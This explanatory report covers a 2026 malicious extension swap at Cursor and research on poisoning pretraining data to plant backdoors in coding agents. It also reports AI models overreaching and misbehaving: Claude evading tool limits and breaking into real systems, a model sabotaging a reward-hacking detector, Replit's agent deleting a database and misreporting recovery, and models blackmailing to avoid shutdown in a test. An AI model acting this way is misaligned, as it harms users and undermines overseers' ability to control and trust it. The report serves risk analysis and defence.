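Cursor's extension marketplace serves users cached copies of extensions from a public registry called Open VSX. On October 29, 2026, an attacker replaced cached copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension with malicious ones. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the incident lasted from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users. Cursor first listed version 2.1.313 as affected and later added 2.1.312.

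Nobody had broken into Anthropic or Open VSX. Microsoft said its own marketplace and the npm version of Claude Code were unaffected (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The malicious copies carried the extension's real identifier, so a user who checked it would have seen Anthropic's name. A company could have examined security at Anthropic, which wrote the extension, and at Open VSX, which published it, and still have missed where the swap happened.

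Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 13, traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that trains and runs AI models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two break-ins at Fireworks in October. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it, and the attacker used the key to copy data from a storage area the two companies shared. The data was recorded coding agent sessions, mostly from 2025, which Cursor was permitted to use for training models. A few recordings contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of the online services that Cursor's staff used, found more credentials there, and used one of them to reach the marketplace cache.

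Session recordings are the part of this chain specific to coding agents. If an agent opens a file containing a password, the session record will contain it too. A company that keeps millions of sessions for training therefore also keeps some of its users' keys. According to Cursor, the theft exposed session records from fewer than 0.05 percent of the users who had not chosen its Privacy Mode, and API credentials from less than 0.01 percent of customers.

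Cursor's monitoring had already detected an intruder, and the company writes that it had begun revoking credentials while looking for further unauthorized access. In its account, this came before the tampering, which suggests that the attacker used a credential Cursor had not yet revoked.

The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent the attacker details about the machine and its user, added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login, and tried to switch on remote login and keep a connection open. These last two steps mostly failed because switching on remote login requires administrator rights, which an extension rarely has, and because the code contained mistakes.

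Cursor wrote that the step would fail except in "highly unusual circumstances". *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) is less reassuring. Hall works for Phorion, which sells security software for Macs and announced that it had discovered the tampering. He found the same kind of mistakes but pointed out that the attacker's key would work on Macs that already had remote login switched on. Remote login is presumably more common among programmers. The attacker could also have done damage without it. An extension can read the user's files, as the Nx Console attack had shown in May, so a simpler program that copied passwords straight away would probably have succeeded on most of the 5,000 machines.

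Cursor removed the extension, took the whole marketplace offline and got the hosting company to shut down the attacker's server. Uninstalling the extension did not stop the separate programs it had left running, so Cursor published scripts to remove them and advised affected users to replace any credentials on the machine. It then rebuilt the marketplace, replaced all the credentials in its internal systems and stopped running models at Fireworks. It last saw activity from the attacker on November 1.

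The key from Fireworks allowed the attacker to read the stored sessions but not to change them. If it had allowed changes, the attacker could have tried to slip material into data meant for training a model.

### How far and how fast

| Case | How the change got in | Who could receive it | How long | What it did | Discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer 1.84.0, July 2025 | Build-service token with excessive permissions | Users of an extension with nearly a million installs | Days | Told the agent to delete files and cloud resources; a syntax error stopped it | Outside researchers warned AWS, which revoked the token and released 1.85.0 |
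| Nx packages, August 2025 | Publishing token stolen through the project's automation | Anyone who fetched Nx (over 4 million downloads a week) | About 4 hours | Stole credentials, in part with victims' own agents | Users raised the alarm; npm removed the packages |
| Nx Console 18.95.0, May 2026 | Credentials from the TanStack attack | 2.2 million installs, of which perhaps 6,000 received it | 18 minutes | Stole credentials, which led to 3,800 GitHub repositories | Gone from the marketplace in minutes; GitHub replaced its secrets |
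| Plugin4Shell, September 2026 | Missing check on plugin versions (a flaw, not an attack) | Users of any plugin with a hostile owner, in four agents | Until each vendor's fix | Could let the owner run unreviewed code | Air Security found it; Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it |
| Claude Code extension at Cursor, October 2026 | Credentials in recorded agent sessions | At most 5,000 users | About 11 hours | Sent machine details and added a login key; remote login mostly failed | Cursor removed it and rebuilt the marketplace |

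How long a malicious version stays available does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. If the figure of 6,000 is right, the malicious version of Nx Console was installed more than 300 times a minute, compared with at most eight times a minute for the extension at Cursor. At Nx Console's rate, a malicious version would have reached over 200,000 machines in 11 hours, although nobody knows whether the rate would have held. CrowdStrike's faulty file spread much faster, reaching 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes. If editors had waited an hour before installing new versions, no Nx Console user would have received the malicious one automatically. The wait would also delay urgent repairs by an hour, which seems a minor drawback, but it only helps if somebody notices the problem within that hour.

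In two of the four attacks, mistakes in the attackers' code were the main reason the worst outcome didn't happen. It would be unwise to count on such mistakes, because attackers can use any current coding model to find a syntax error in seconds.

The short windows may also overstate how quickly defenders respond. Most of these attacks did something conspicuous within hours, such as posting stolen passwords in public. An altered extension that behaved normally for months, as the SolarWinds updates did, might be on developers' machines now and would be missing from any such table. There is also no good count of how many people who received a malicious version suffered a loss.

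Nobody altered a model in any of the five cases, which made repair much easier. Each publisher could supply a clean version, and users could tell whether they had the bad one from its version number or from the file fingerprints that AWS and Cursor published. A customer who reaches a model over the internet has no file to check. If someone changed the model on the provider's servers, its name in the customer's editor could stay the same.

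## October 2025 to November 2026: compromise planted in training data

Developers collect most of a language model's training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an outsider can influence what the model learns without breaking into anything. In 2020, Schuster's team taught small completion models to recommend insecure code. But nobody knew how much text an attacker would have to plant to affect a large model, or whether the effect would survive the further training that turns a model into a coding agent. Researchers partly answered the first question in October 2025 and the second a year later.

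### What a model learns, and from whom

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. After every batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages. It can then continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or use tools.

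It learns to do that in the second stage, post-training, from a much smaller amount of selected material. This material typically includes examples of good answers, pairs of answers with the better one marked, and exercises that a program can check, for example by confirming that a command listed the right files. A future coding agent also learns to request tool calls at this stage.

Developers usually choose post-training data privately, so outsiders rarely have access to it. Pretraining text is much more open, and no team can read it all. At an ordinary reading speed, one person would need well over a thousand years to read the largest collection used in the 2025 experiments, and developers of leading models use far more. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that pretraining normally accounts for most of the computing and data, and that tendencies a model acquires there may be difficult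 to overwrite. A developer therefore can't assume that careful post-training will remove what the model learned earlier.

Companies that adapt a downloaded model are exposed in the second stage too. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run malicious code. Like the owner of a malicious package, the attacker only has to publish something that the company chooses to use.

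### 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch in the largest experiment of its kind at the time. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and were trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Larger models generally got more text, following a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and trained each combination three times.

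The researchers tried to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, which is a fairly harmless behaviour. They chose it because they could measure it directly after pretraining, whereas many other behaviours show up only once a model has learned to follow instructions. They scored how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 points as a successful attack because the text was noticeably damaged at that level. The rise exceeded 200 points at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

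Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model learned the behaviour about as well as the smallest, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

Earlier studies had described the amount of poisoned text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1 percent. For the 13-billion-weight model, that would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. For a model trained on trillions of tokens, it would be millions of documents. The largest models would then be the safest, because an attacker would have to plant more documents as the training data grew. But if attackers need only a fixed number of documents, more training data gives them more places to plant those documents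 without adding to their work. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the poison being a smaller share of the data.

The researchers also tested the finding in other settings. They taught a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the share of poisoned text between 0.1 and 5 percent. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share. The same was true in post-training, where they planted a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success on an open model from Meta, and the pattern was the same in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

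The experiments had two large gaps. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, and when they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the effect slowly weakened. They also tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish. An agent might need many more examples to learn to run a particular command in the right situation. They named backdoors in agents as a subject for future work.

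### What gets past the filters

Text on a web page becomes training data only if a crawler visits the page, a program extracts the text, and the developer's filters let it through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this would happen to comments that strangers leave on other people's websites.

The researchers examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training sets draw on, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced comments in stored copies of the pages, leaving the real websites untouched, and processed the copies with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. Text extraction kept 72 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those got through the filters. Multiplied together, these figures imply that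 planted comments could reach the training data through about 0.13 percent of all pages.

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067 percent). The comparison is a little misleading, because the first figure measures how much of the web strangers can post to in this way, and one attacker would have to post on every suitable page to fill all of it.

Graf and colleagues also calculated that an attacker would have to try posting on between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into a training set, which they consider feasible with automation. They took the figure of 250 from Souly's experiments, where a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, but their own comments averaged fewer than 40 words. It is uncertain whether 250 texts that short would have any effect, so the calculation may understate the difficulty of the attack. Websites may also block automated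 comments in ways the researchers couldn't see, and large developers may filter training data differently.

The study found that the filters judge each page as a whole, so a good article can help a stranger's comment below it pass. Developers could remove comments before training or filter them separately. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly's team had planted, but about two thirds of the false claims the researchers had planted kept their meaning.

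### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) took up both questions that Souly's team had left open. It assumed an attacker who can publish text on the web but knows nothing about how the developer trains the model and can't tamper with the later training or the finished product.

The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Each learned from 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of which they had poisoned. They then used only clean data in post-training, which turned each model into an agent that works through the command line. The models learned first from examples of good responses, then from comparisons between better and worse ones, and finally from practice on command-line tasks that a program could check.

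If the attack worked, then whenever the trigger appeared in its input, the finished agent would issue a command that would let an outsider run programs on the user's machine. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger, each on about a thousand prompts that weren't in the training data, and trained each poisoned model three times. The table shows the average share of prompts for which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

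| Size of model | One kind of trigger | Another kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |

These results are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the other, the figures for the largest model were 3.2 and 0.0 percent. An attacker who simply posted a lot of malicious text could therefore easily achieve nothing.

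Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the largest model, under the more effective kind of trigger, the rate was 92.0 percent after the first step of post-training, 91.3 percent after the second and 92.7 percent after the third. It had been low before post-training because the backdoor depended on the model knowing how an agent is supposed to respond, which the model then learned from the developer's clean data.

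The success rate rose with model size for both kinds of trigger. Hu and colleagues think larger models may be better at retaining a rare association through later training. Graf's team found nearly the opposite when they planted a preference for one brand over another in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. After clean post-training, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

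The two results may be compatible. Graf's planted preference had no trigger, so ordinary training on conversations could weaken it. A backdoor produces no bad behavior for clean training to correct while its trigger is absent, which is probably also why the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived. But the two teams also used different models, post-training data and measures, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

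### Thirty-two tries and an unchanged score

A model's output varies from one run to the next because the software picks each token partly at random. Hu and colleagues therefore ran every prompt 32 times and counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if the unwanted command appeared in at least one run. They argue that this measure fits the threat because an agent in use would encounter the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

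The measure makes the backdoor look more reliable than it would be on a single try. If the command has a chance *p* of appearing on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)³². If all prompts had the same risk, a result of 92.7 percent would imply a chance of about 8 percent per try, and 10.5 percent would imply about one in 300. Some prompts are presumably riskier than others, so the average chance per try is probably higher than these figures.

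An 8% rate would still be very bad in a popular product. If 100,000 developers each encountered the trigger once, about 8,000 of their agents would issue the command. It would then run unless a sandbox, a filter or a person stopped it.

Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of runs on the test prompts and never on one standard set of command-line tasks. Models trained without poison never issued it, even when the trigger was present, so the poison must have been the cause.

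The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. On general benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean model 58.3 percent. On command-line tasks, the poisoned models began with the right command 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the clean model. They matched the whole reference answer 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for the clean model.

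Capability tests miss this backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger, which could be any word, name or combination of circumstances. They would have missed Schuster's targeted backdoor for the same reason. Adding more ordinary tasks hardly helps. Even at the highest rate Hu and colleagues saw without a trigger, a tester who ran a thousand tasks once each would expect to see the command less than once.

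### How far this is from a commercial model

The largest model in these experiments had 4 billion weights. Leading commercial models are far larger, and their developers often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training. Nobody has published a test of whether a backdoor survives that stage. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great at commercial scale, because the success rate was still rising with model size. But they were extrapolating from three model sizes, and their best model matched the reference answer on about one command-line task in nine. Today's coding agents have also had much more post-training than these models did.

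Hu and colleagues also added their poisoned documents to a collection that other people had already filtered, so the documents never had to pass a filter. A large laboratory would at least remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and might screen for suspicious instructions. The researchers believe their documents would be hard to screen out, but they didn't test this.

The poisoned 0.1 percent of the text in this experiment came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the 250 in Souly's headline result. Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model once with only 2,500 poisoned documents, using the less effective kind of trigger, and the agent still issued the command for 1.4 percent of prompts. A run with 20 times as much poison gave a lower rate, 0.8 percent, so chance evidently plays a large part at these levels. Because all three sizes of model were trained on the same amount of text,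 the experiment can't show whether the number of documents needed to plant a command stays constant as training data grows. The two papers together therefore don't establish that 250 web pages can take over a coding agent.

The planted behaviour was a single fixed command. A provider that discovered such a command could probably block it in the harness within hours and retrain the model later. Hu and colleagues think checking an agent's actions is the more practical defence, because it works whatever the trigger is. Such checks would be much less effective against an agent that wrote a subtle flaw into each project it edited, adapting the flaw to the surrounding code. Hu and colleagues call this possibility particularly worrying and leave open whether anyone could plant such behaviour as durably as the fixed command.

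Neither paper reports that anyone has poisoned a leading model in commercial use this way. That is only mildly reassuring, since an untriggered backdoor would leave no evidence in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which seems to include planted backdoors, is low. The company was judging its own models, two months before Hu's results came out.

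### Checking a finished model

A customer who can't inspect the training data can try to find the poison in the model. The scanner that Yan and colleagues described in March 2026 relies on the fact that once a poisoned code model has written the first token of the malicious code, it tends to write the rest, even without the trigger.

The scanner therefore supplies possible first tokens itself. For each kind of flaw, it takes 20 harmless unfinished programs, adds the same token to the end of each, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with other tokens from a large vocabulary. If the continuations of different programs have the same structure, a second language model checks whether that shared code contains the flaw.

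An older scanner, BAIT, looked for identical text instead of identical structure. It wrongly flagged about 70 percent of clean models, because harmless code is repetitive too. For example, a model that has started to list the months will continue the same way in any program. Yan's scanner wrongly flagged an average of 7.4 percent of clean models. In the main tests, it flagged all 84 poisoned models, each with about 7 billion weights, although in a few it picked out the wrong piece of code. A scan took just under an hour on average.

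A false alarm rate of 7.4 percent would be a nuisance if poisoning were rare. If one model in a hundred were poisoned, a customer who scanned a thousand models would get ten correct alarms and about 73 false ones. But the scanner also shows the code that triggered the alarm, so a programmer could dismiss many of the false alarms fairly quickly.

A more serious limit is that whoever runs the scan has to name the flaws in advance and supply suitable unfinished programs. The main tests covered three well-known flaws, and a smaller test covered two more. The researchers put the poison into fine-tuning data, where it made up 1 to 5 percent of the examples, a much larger share than in the pretraining experiments. With less poison in one model, they found no level at which the attack worked well and the scanner missed it. When they planted three different versions of one flaw in the same model,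 the scanner found two.

All of these models completed code, and none was an agent. Yan and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to compromised agents, but a scan for a few known code flaws would probably miss a dangerous command like the one in Hu's backdoor. Someone could perhaps adapt the scanner to look for such commands instead, since an agent that has begun one may also tend to finish it.

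A model's developer can also check the training data, but two studies from late 2026 suggest that such checks may be less reliable than they seem. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data that passed a safety monitor but still made a small research model misaligned. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data that has little effect by itself can create a backdoor when combined with clean data, so checking each dataset separately may miss the danger.

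### One text, several model families

Switching to another company's model avoids a backdoor that exists only in the first company's weights, but it may not avoid one that came from the public web, because model developers collect text from many of the same places. Common Crawl supplied 97 percent of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of the documents in two other large open training sets, according to Graf and colleagues. The companies behind the leading coding agents don't publish their sources in such detail, but if they use the same pages, one set of poisoned documents could end up in several model families.

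No one knows whether the backdoor would work in all of them. Each company filters its data and trains its models differently, and neither Souly's team nor Hu's trained different companies' models on the same poisoned data and compared the results. Hu's attack didn't depend on knowing the developer's methods, which makes a shared backdoor somewhat more plausible.

Such an attack would be slow and hard to target. The attacker would have to publish the documents and wait months or years for developers to collect them, train a model and release it. The attacker couldn't choose which companies were affected, and could only learn whether the attack had worked by testing the finished products. A criminal group that wants passwords quickly would do better with a stolen publishing key. The attack better suits patient attackers, such as the intruders who stayed inside SolarWinds for more than a year.

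Repair would also be slow. A developer that discovered poisoned pages in its pretraining data would first have to work out which of its models had been trained on them. Training against a known trigger might suppress the behaviour, but the developer could be sure of removing it only by going back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on any of those pages. If the pages were spread throughout the data, as in Souly's and Hu's experiments, the developer would have to restart pretraining.

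## 2025 and 2026: misbehaviour that nobody planted

A language model can also acquire a harmful tendency when nobody has poisoned its data. Its developer may have caused the problem through its own training methods, and has no poisoned pages to trace or attacker to look for. Whether such a tendency could harm many software projects at once depends on how similarly copies of the model behave in practice.

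### Why copies of a model may fail alike

A provider runs many copies of a model, all with the same weights. If one copy is likely to sabotage a program in a certain situation, every other copy is equally likely to do so. A thousand copies could therefore plant the same flaw without communicating, whereas a thousand dishonest programmers would have to contact each other first, and one of them might reveal the plan.

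Suppose a company hires a thousand programmers, and each has a 1 percent chance of being a saboteur, independently of the others. The company should expect about ten saboteurs and will almost certainly have at least one. Now suppose it runs a thousand copies of a model instead, and there is a 1 percent chance that training gave the model a tendency to sabotage. The expected number is still ten, but the actual number will be either zero or, if the tendency always shows itself, a thousand. A second copy would also be a poor reviewer of the first copy's code, because it would have the same tendency.

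This argument depends on the copies being identical and in the same situation. Copies of one version have the same weights, but providers serve several versions at a time and can put different safeguards around one model. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model. A classifier might block an action in one configuration but not in the other.

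The situations also differ, because each developer's project and instructions become part of the model's input. Even the name given to the AI can affect its behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research. It sabotaged the research much more often when the story gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", although the rate was still quite high with its own name.

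Random sampling also makes the copies behave less uniformly. In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, but not in the other 34, although all the runs used the same weights.

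At that rate, a thousand runs of the test would produce about 210 such cases, give or take 25, although nobody could say beforehand which runs they would be. Sampling reduces the share of copies that misbehave, but it doesn't make their total number hard to predict. With only 43 runs, though, the true rate could easily be as low as 11 percent or as high as 35 percent.

The argument therefore holds in a weaker form. All copies have the same tendency, but how many act on it depends on how strong it is and how similar their situations are. Many of those situations are similar, since fixing a failing test in a popular framework is much the same job everywhere. A tendency that appeared in one run in five would probably be noticed early in a widely used product, but one that depended on a rare condition might not be.

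### Insecure code and malicious advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training a model on a narrow coding task can affect its behaviour far outside programming. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as those that praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

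The researchers also trained one model on secure code and another on similar insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause misalignment. The most likely explanation is that the misaligned model learned something more general from its examples, roughly that it was the sort of assistant that harms its users without telling them.

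The 20 percent figure is for questions the researchers had selected. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, and it was lower still for most of the other models they tried. Every training example also contained a flaw, whereas most code in ordinary training data is sound and most of its flaws are honest mistakes. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own mediocre code should expect it to write more mediocre code, but this experiment is little evidence that the model would act maliciously.

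### Cheating in training

Anthropic's researchers used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). When a model practises on automatically checked tasks, training reinforces whatever passes the check. Sometimes the model passes without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may make the tests report success regardless of the result.

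MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used in developing Claude and that they knew could be cheated on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do worse on tests of quite different behaviour. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reported that the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of this.

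The sabotage happened during ordinary-looking programming work. The researchers ran the model in Claude Code and asked it to help with their own project, which included a program for detecting reward hacking. In 12 percent of attempts, the model deliberately weakened that program. A customer in the same position would have received code that looked like an honest attempt but worked badly.

The result is only partly "natural", the word used in the paper's title, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose the vulnerable tasks. But current models have been trained on public web text that contains plenty of information about such tricks, and no developer can be sure that its practice tasks have no loopholes.

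Several remedies helped. Preventing the cheating kept the wider misbehaviour from developing. Standard safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations, made the model behave well in conversation but left much of its misbehaviour as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. Another remedy was a line in the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. As in Betley's security-class experiment, the same act did much less damage to the model's general behaviour when the instructions made it legitimate.

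Anthropic has started using this last remedy when training Claude. It limits how far the damage spreads, but a model that has learned to cheat on tests may still cheat on a customer's tests.

Released models still seem to cheat. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, describes models that wrote convincing accounts of work they hadn't done. These accounts sometimes deceived a second AI reviewing the work, even though it had been told to look for that type of cheating. Models that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review less critical. These are one organisation's observations and don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

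### What Claude did on other people's websites

Most misbehaviour that companies have reported outside such experiments is careless overreach, in which the model crosses a limit while trying to do the task it was given. This is less sinister than deliberate harm, in which the model works against what the user wants, as the model in the cheating study did when it weakened the detector.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes overreach by Claude. The model used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

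In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip through the Philadelphia police's online form for unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody. But Fortune, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), reported that the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic didn't publish the number of incidents or the share of runs they occurred in, so it is unclear how often Claude does this. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and was clearly dishonest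 in fewer than two in a million. The monitoring found no overtly malicious actions.

These rates are low for one user but less so for a whole service. If a provider's model gave 100 million responses a day, it could circumvent restrictions thousands of times daily and still be under the first figure. The monitoring also counts only the misbehaviour it detects, so it is better evidence about clumsy overreach than about well-hidden sabotage.

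Anthropic found most of the October cases in a review of past transcripts that it had begun in July, after more serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It discovered the earliest, from January 2026, only in August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

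The false instructions explain only part of what happened. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also noted that the models had stuck to the exercises they were given, hadn't tried to hide what they did and hadn't coordinated with other agents. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins this severe, but in the October cases Claude also worked around limits during everyday activities such as looking things up.

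In response to the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring tools reliably caught such behaviour. It reported that the tools blocked every case it had described. The suspension did not apply to the agents that customers were running.

Overreach occurs in more than one model family. Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, compares the October cases with incidents in which OpenAI's agents worked together to break into websites while looking for information. Anthropic and OpenAI both train their agents to finish tasks, which may be part of the cause. If so, switching providers wouldn't help much.

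Programmers have had the same problem in their own projects. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. In February 2026, NDTV reported that Anthropic had found that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, took risky actions without permission in coding tasks and sent unauthorised emails.

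Such accidents tend to harm one user at a time and in different ways, and no attacker is waiting to exploit them. They would come closer to mass compromise if many agents took the same shortcut. For example, an agent that disabled a security check whenever it kept a test from passing would put a similar weakness into every project where this happened. None of the cases above shows this happening on a large scale.

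Anthropic has published research case studies of more deliberate misbehaviour, in which agents altered records or hid a code change. It also describes models pursuing their own goals against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model. The case studies are meant to help developers measure failures that had been fairly abstract. None of the public reports discussed here shows a released coding agent deliberately sabotaging customers' software because of a tendency nobody planted.

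### How likely Anthropic considers sabotage

Anthropic has estimated the risk of deliberate harm in a series of reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), found a very low but not fully negligible risk that the own actions of Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report defined sabotage narrowly and excluded lesser forms of misalignment, such as writing code that merely satisfies the tests, so it did not cover much of the misbehaviour that programmers meet.

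Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gave almost the same rating. According to SOFX, Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of critical code, backdoors that would help future misaligned models, and sabotage at competing AI developers. SOFX says Anthropic was confident largely because Opus 4.6 was similar to earlier models, which many people had used without any sign of intentional sabotage.

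By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These ratings are not numerical, so "low" could cover a wide range of probabilities.

In the August report, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from the models' work for outside users than from use inside the company, and that somebody is "somewhat likely" to mitigate it. Its reasons are roughly that outsiders use the models less intensively and more conservatively for such work. This makes sense if the main fear is a model corrupting safety research or escaping from Anthropic's computers. It is less reassuring about customers' software, where a modest flaw that the model repeated in thousands of products could do serious damage, even if it fell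 short of catastrophe.

Anthropic also separates misalignment that appears only in certain contexts from "pervasive" misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs. Pervasive misalignment is the clearest example of what one would expect from the argument about shared weights. Anthropic considers a severe, unknown case "very unlikely", but if one existed, it rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely". Its confidence about this risk comes mainly from the belief that it would have noticed such misalignment.

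That belief depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without detection. If that claim is wrong, a clean record is much weaker evidence. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that some misalignment occurs only in contexts that are hard to find.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed both the February and the August reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted copy and other materials. It found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but saw places where more analysis would have helped. In the later *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied solely on the internal version of the report and did a relatively lightweight review. They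 could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence as Anthropic described it, but not whether the description was accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the later review but did neither.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that the August report covers events only up to July 15, which now seems a long time ago. Anthropic disclosed the first break-ins on July 30, and AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 on August 4. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that it had not yet reviewed AISI's transcripts. It has since updated its assessment for a newer model, Mythos 5.2, covering what has changed (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

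### Does better training carry over to new situations?

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training hadn't taught the models how to behave as agents, because it had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools. In the test, the models seemed to fall back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining, including from science fiction. MacDiarmid's team had seen a similar gap between conversation and agentic work.

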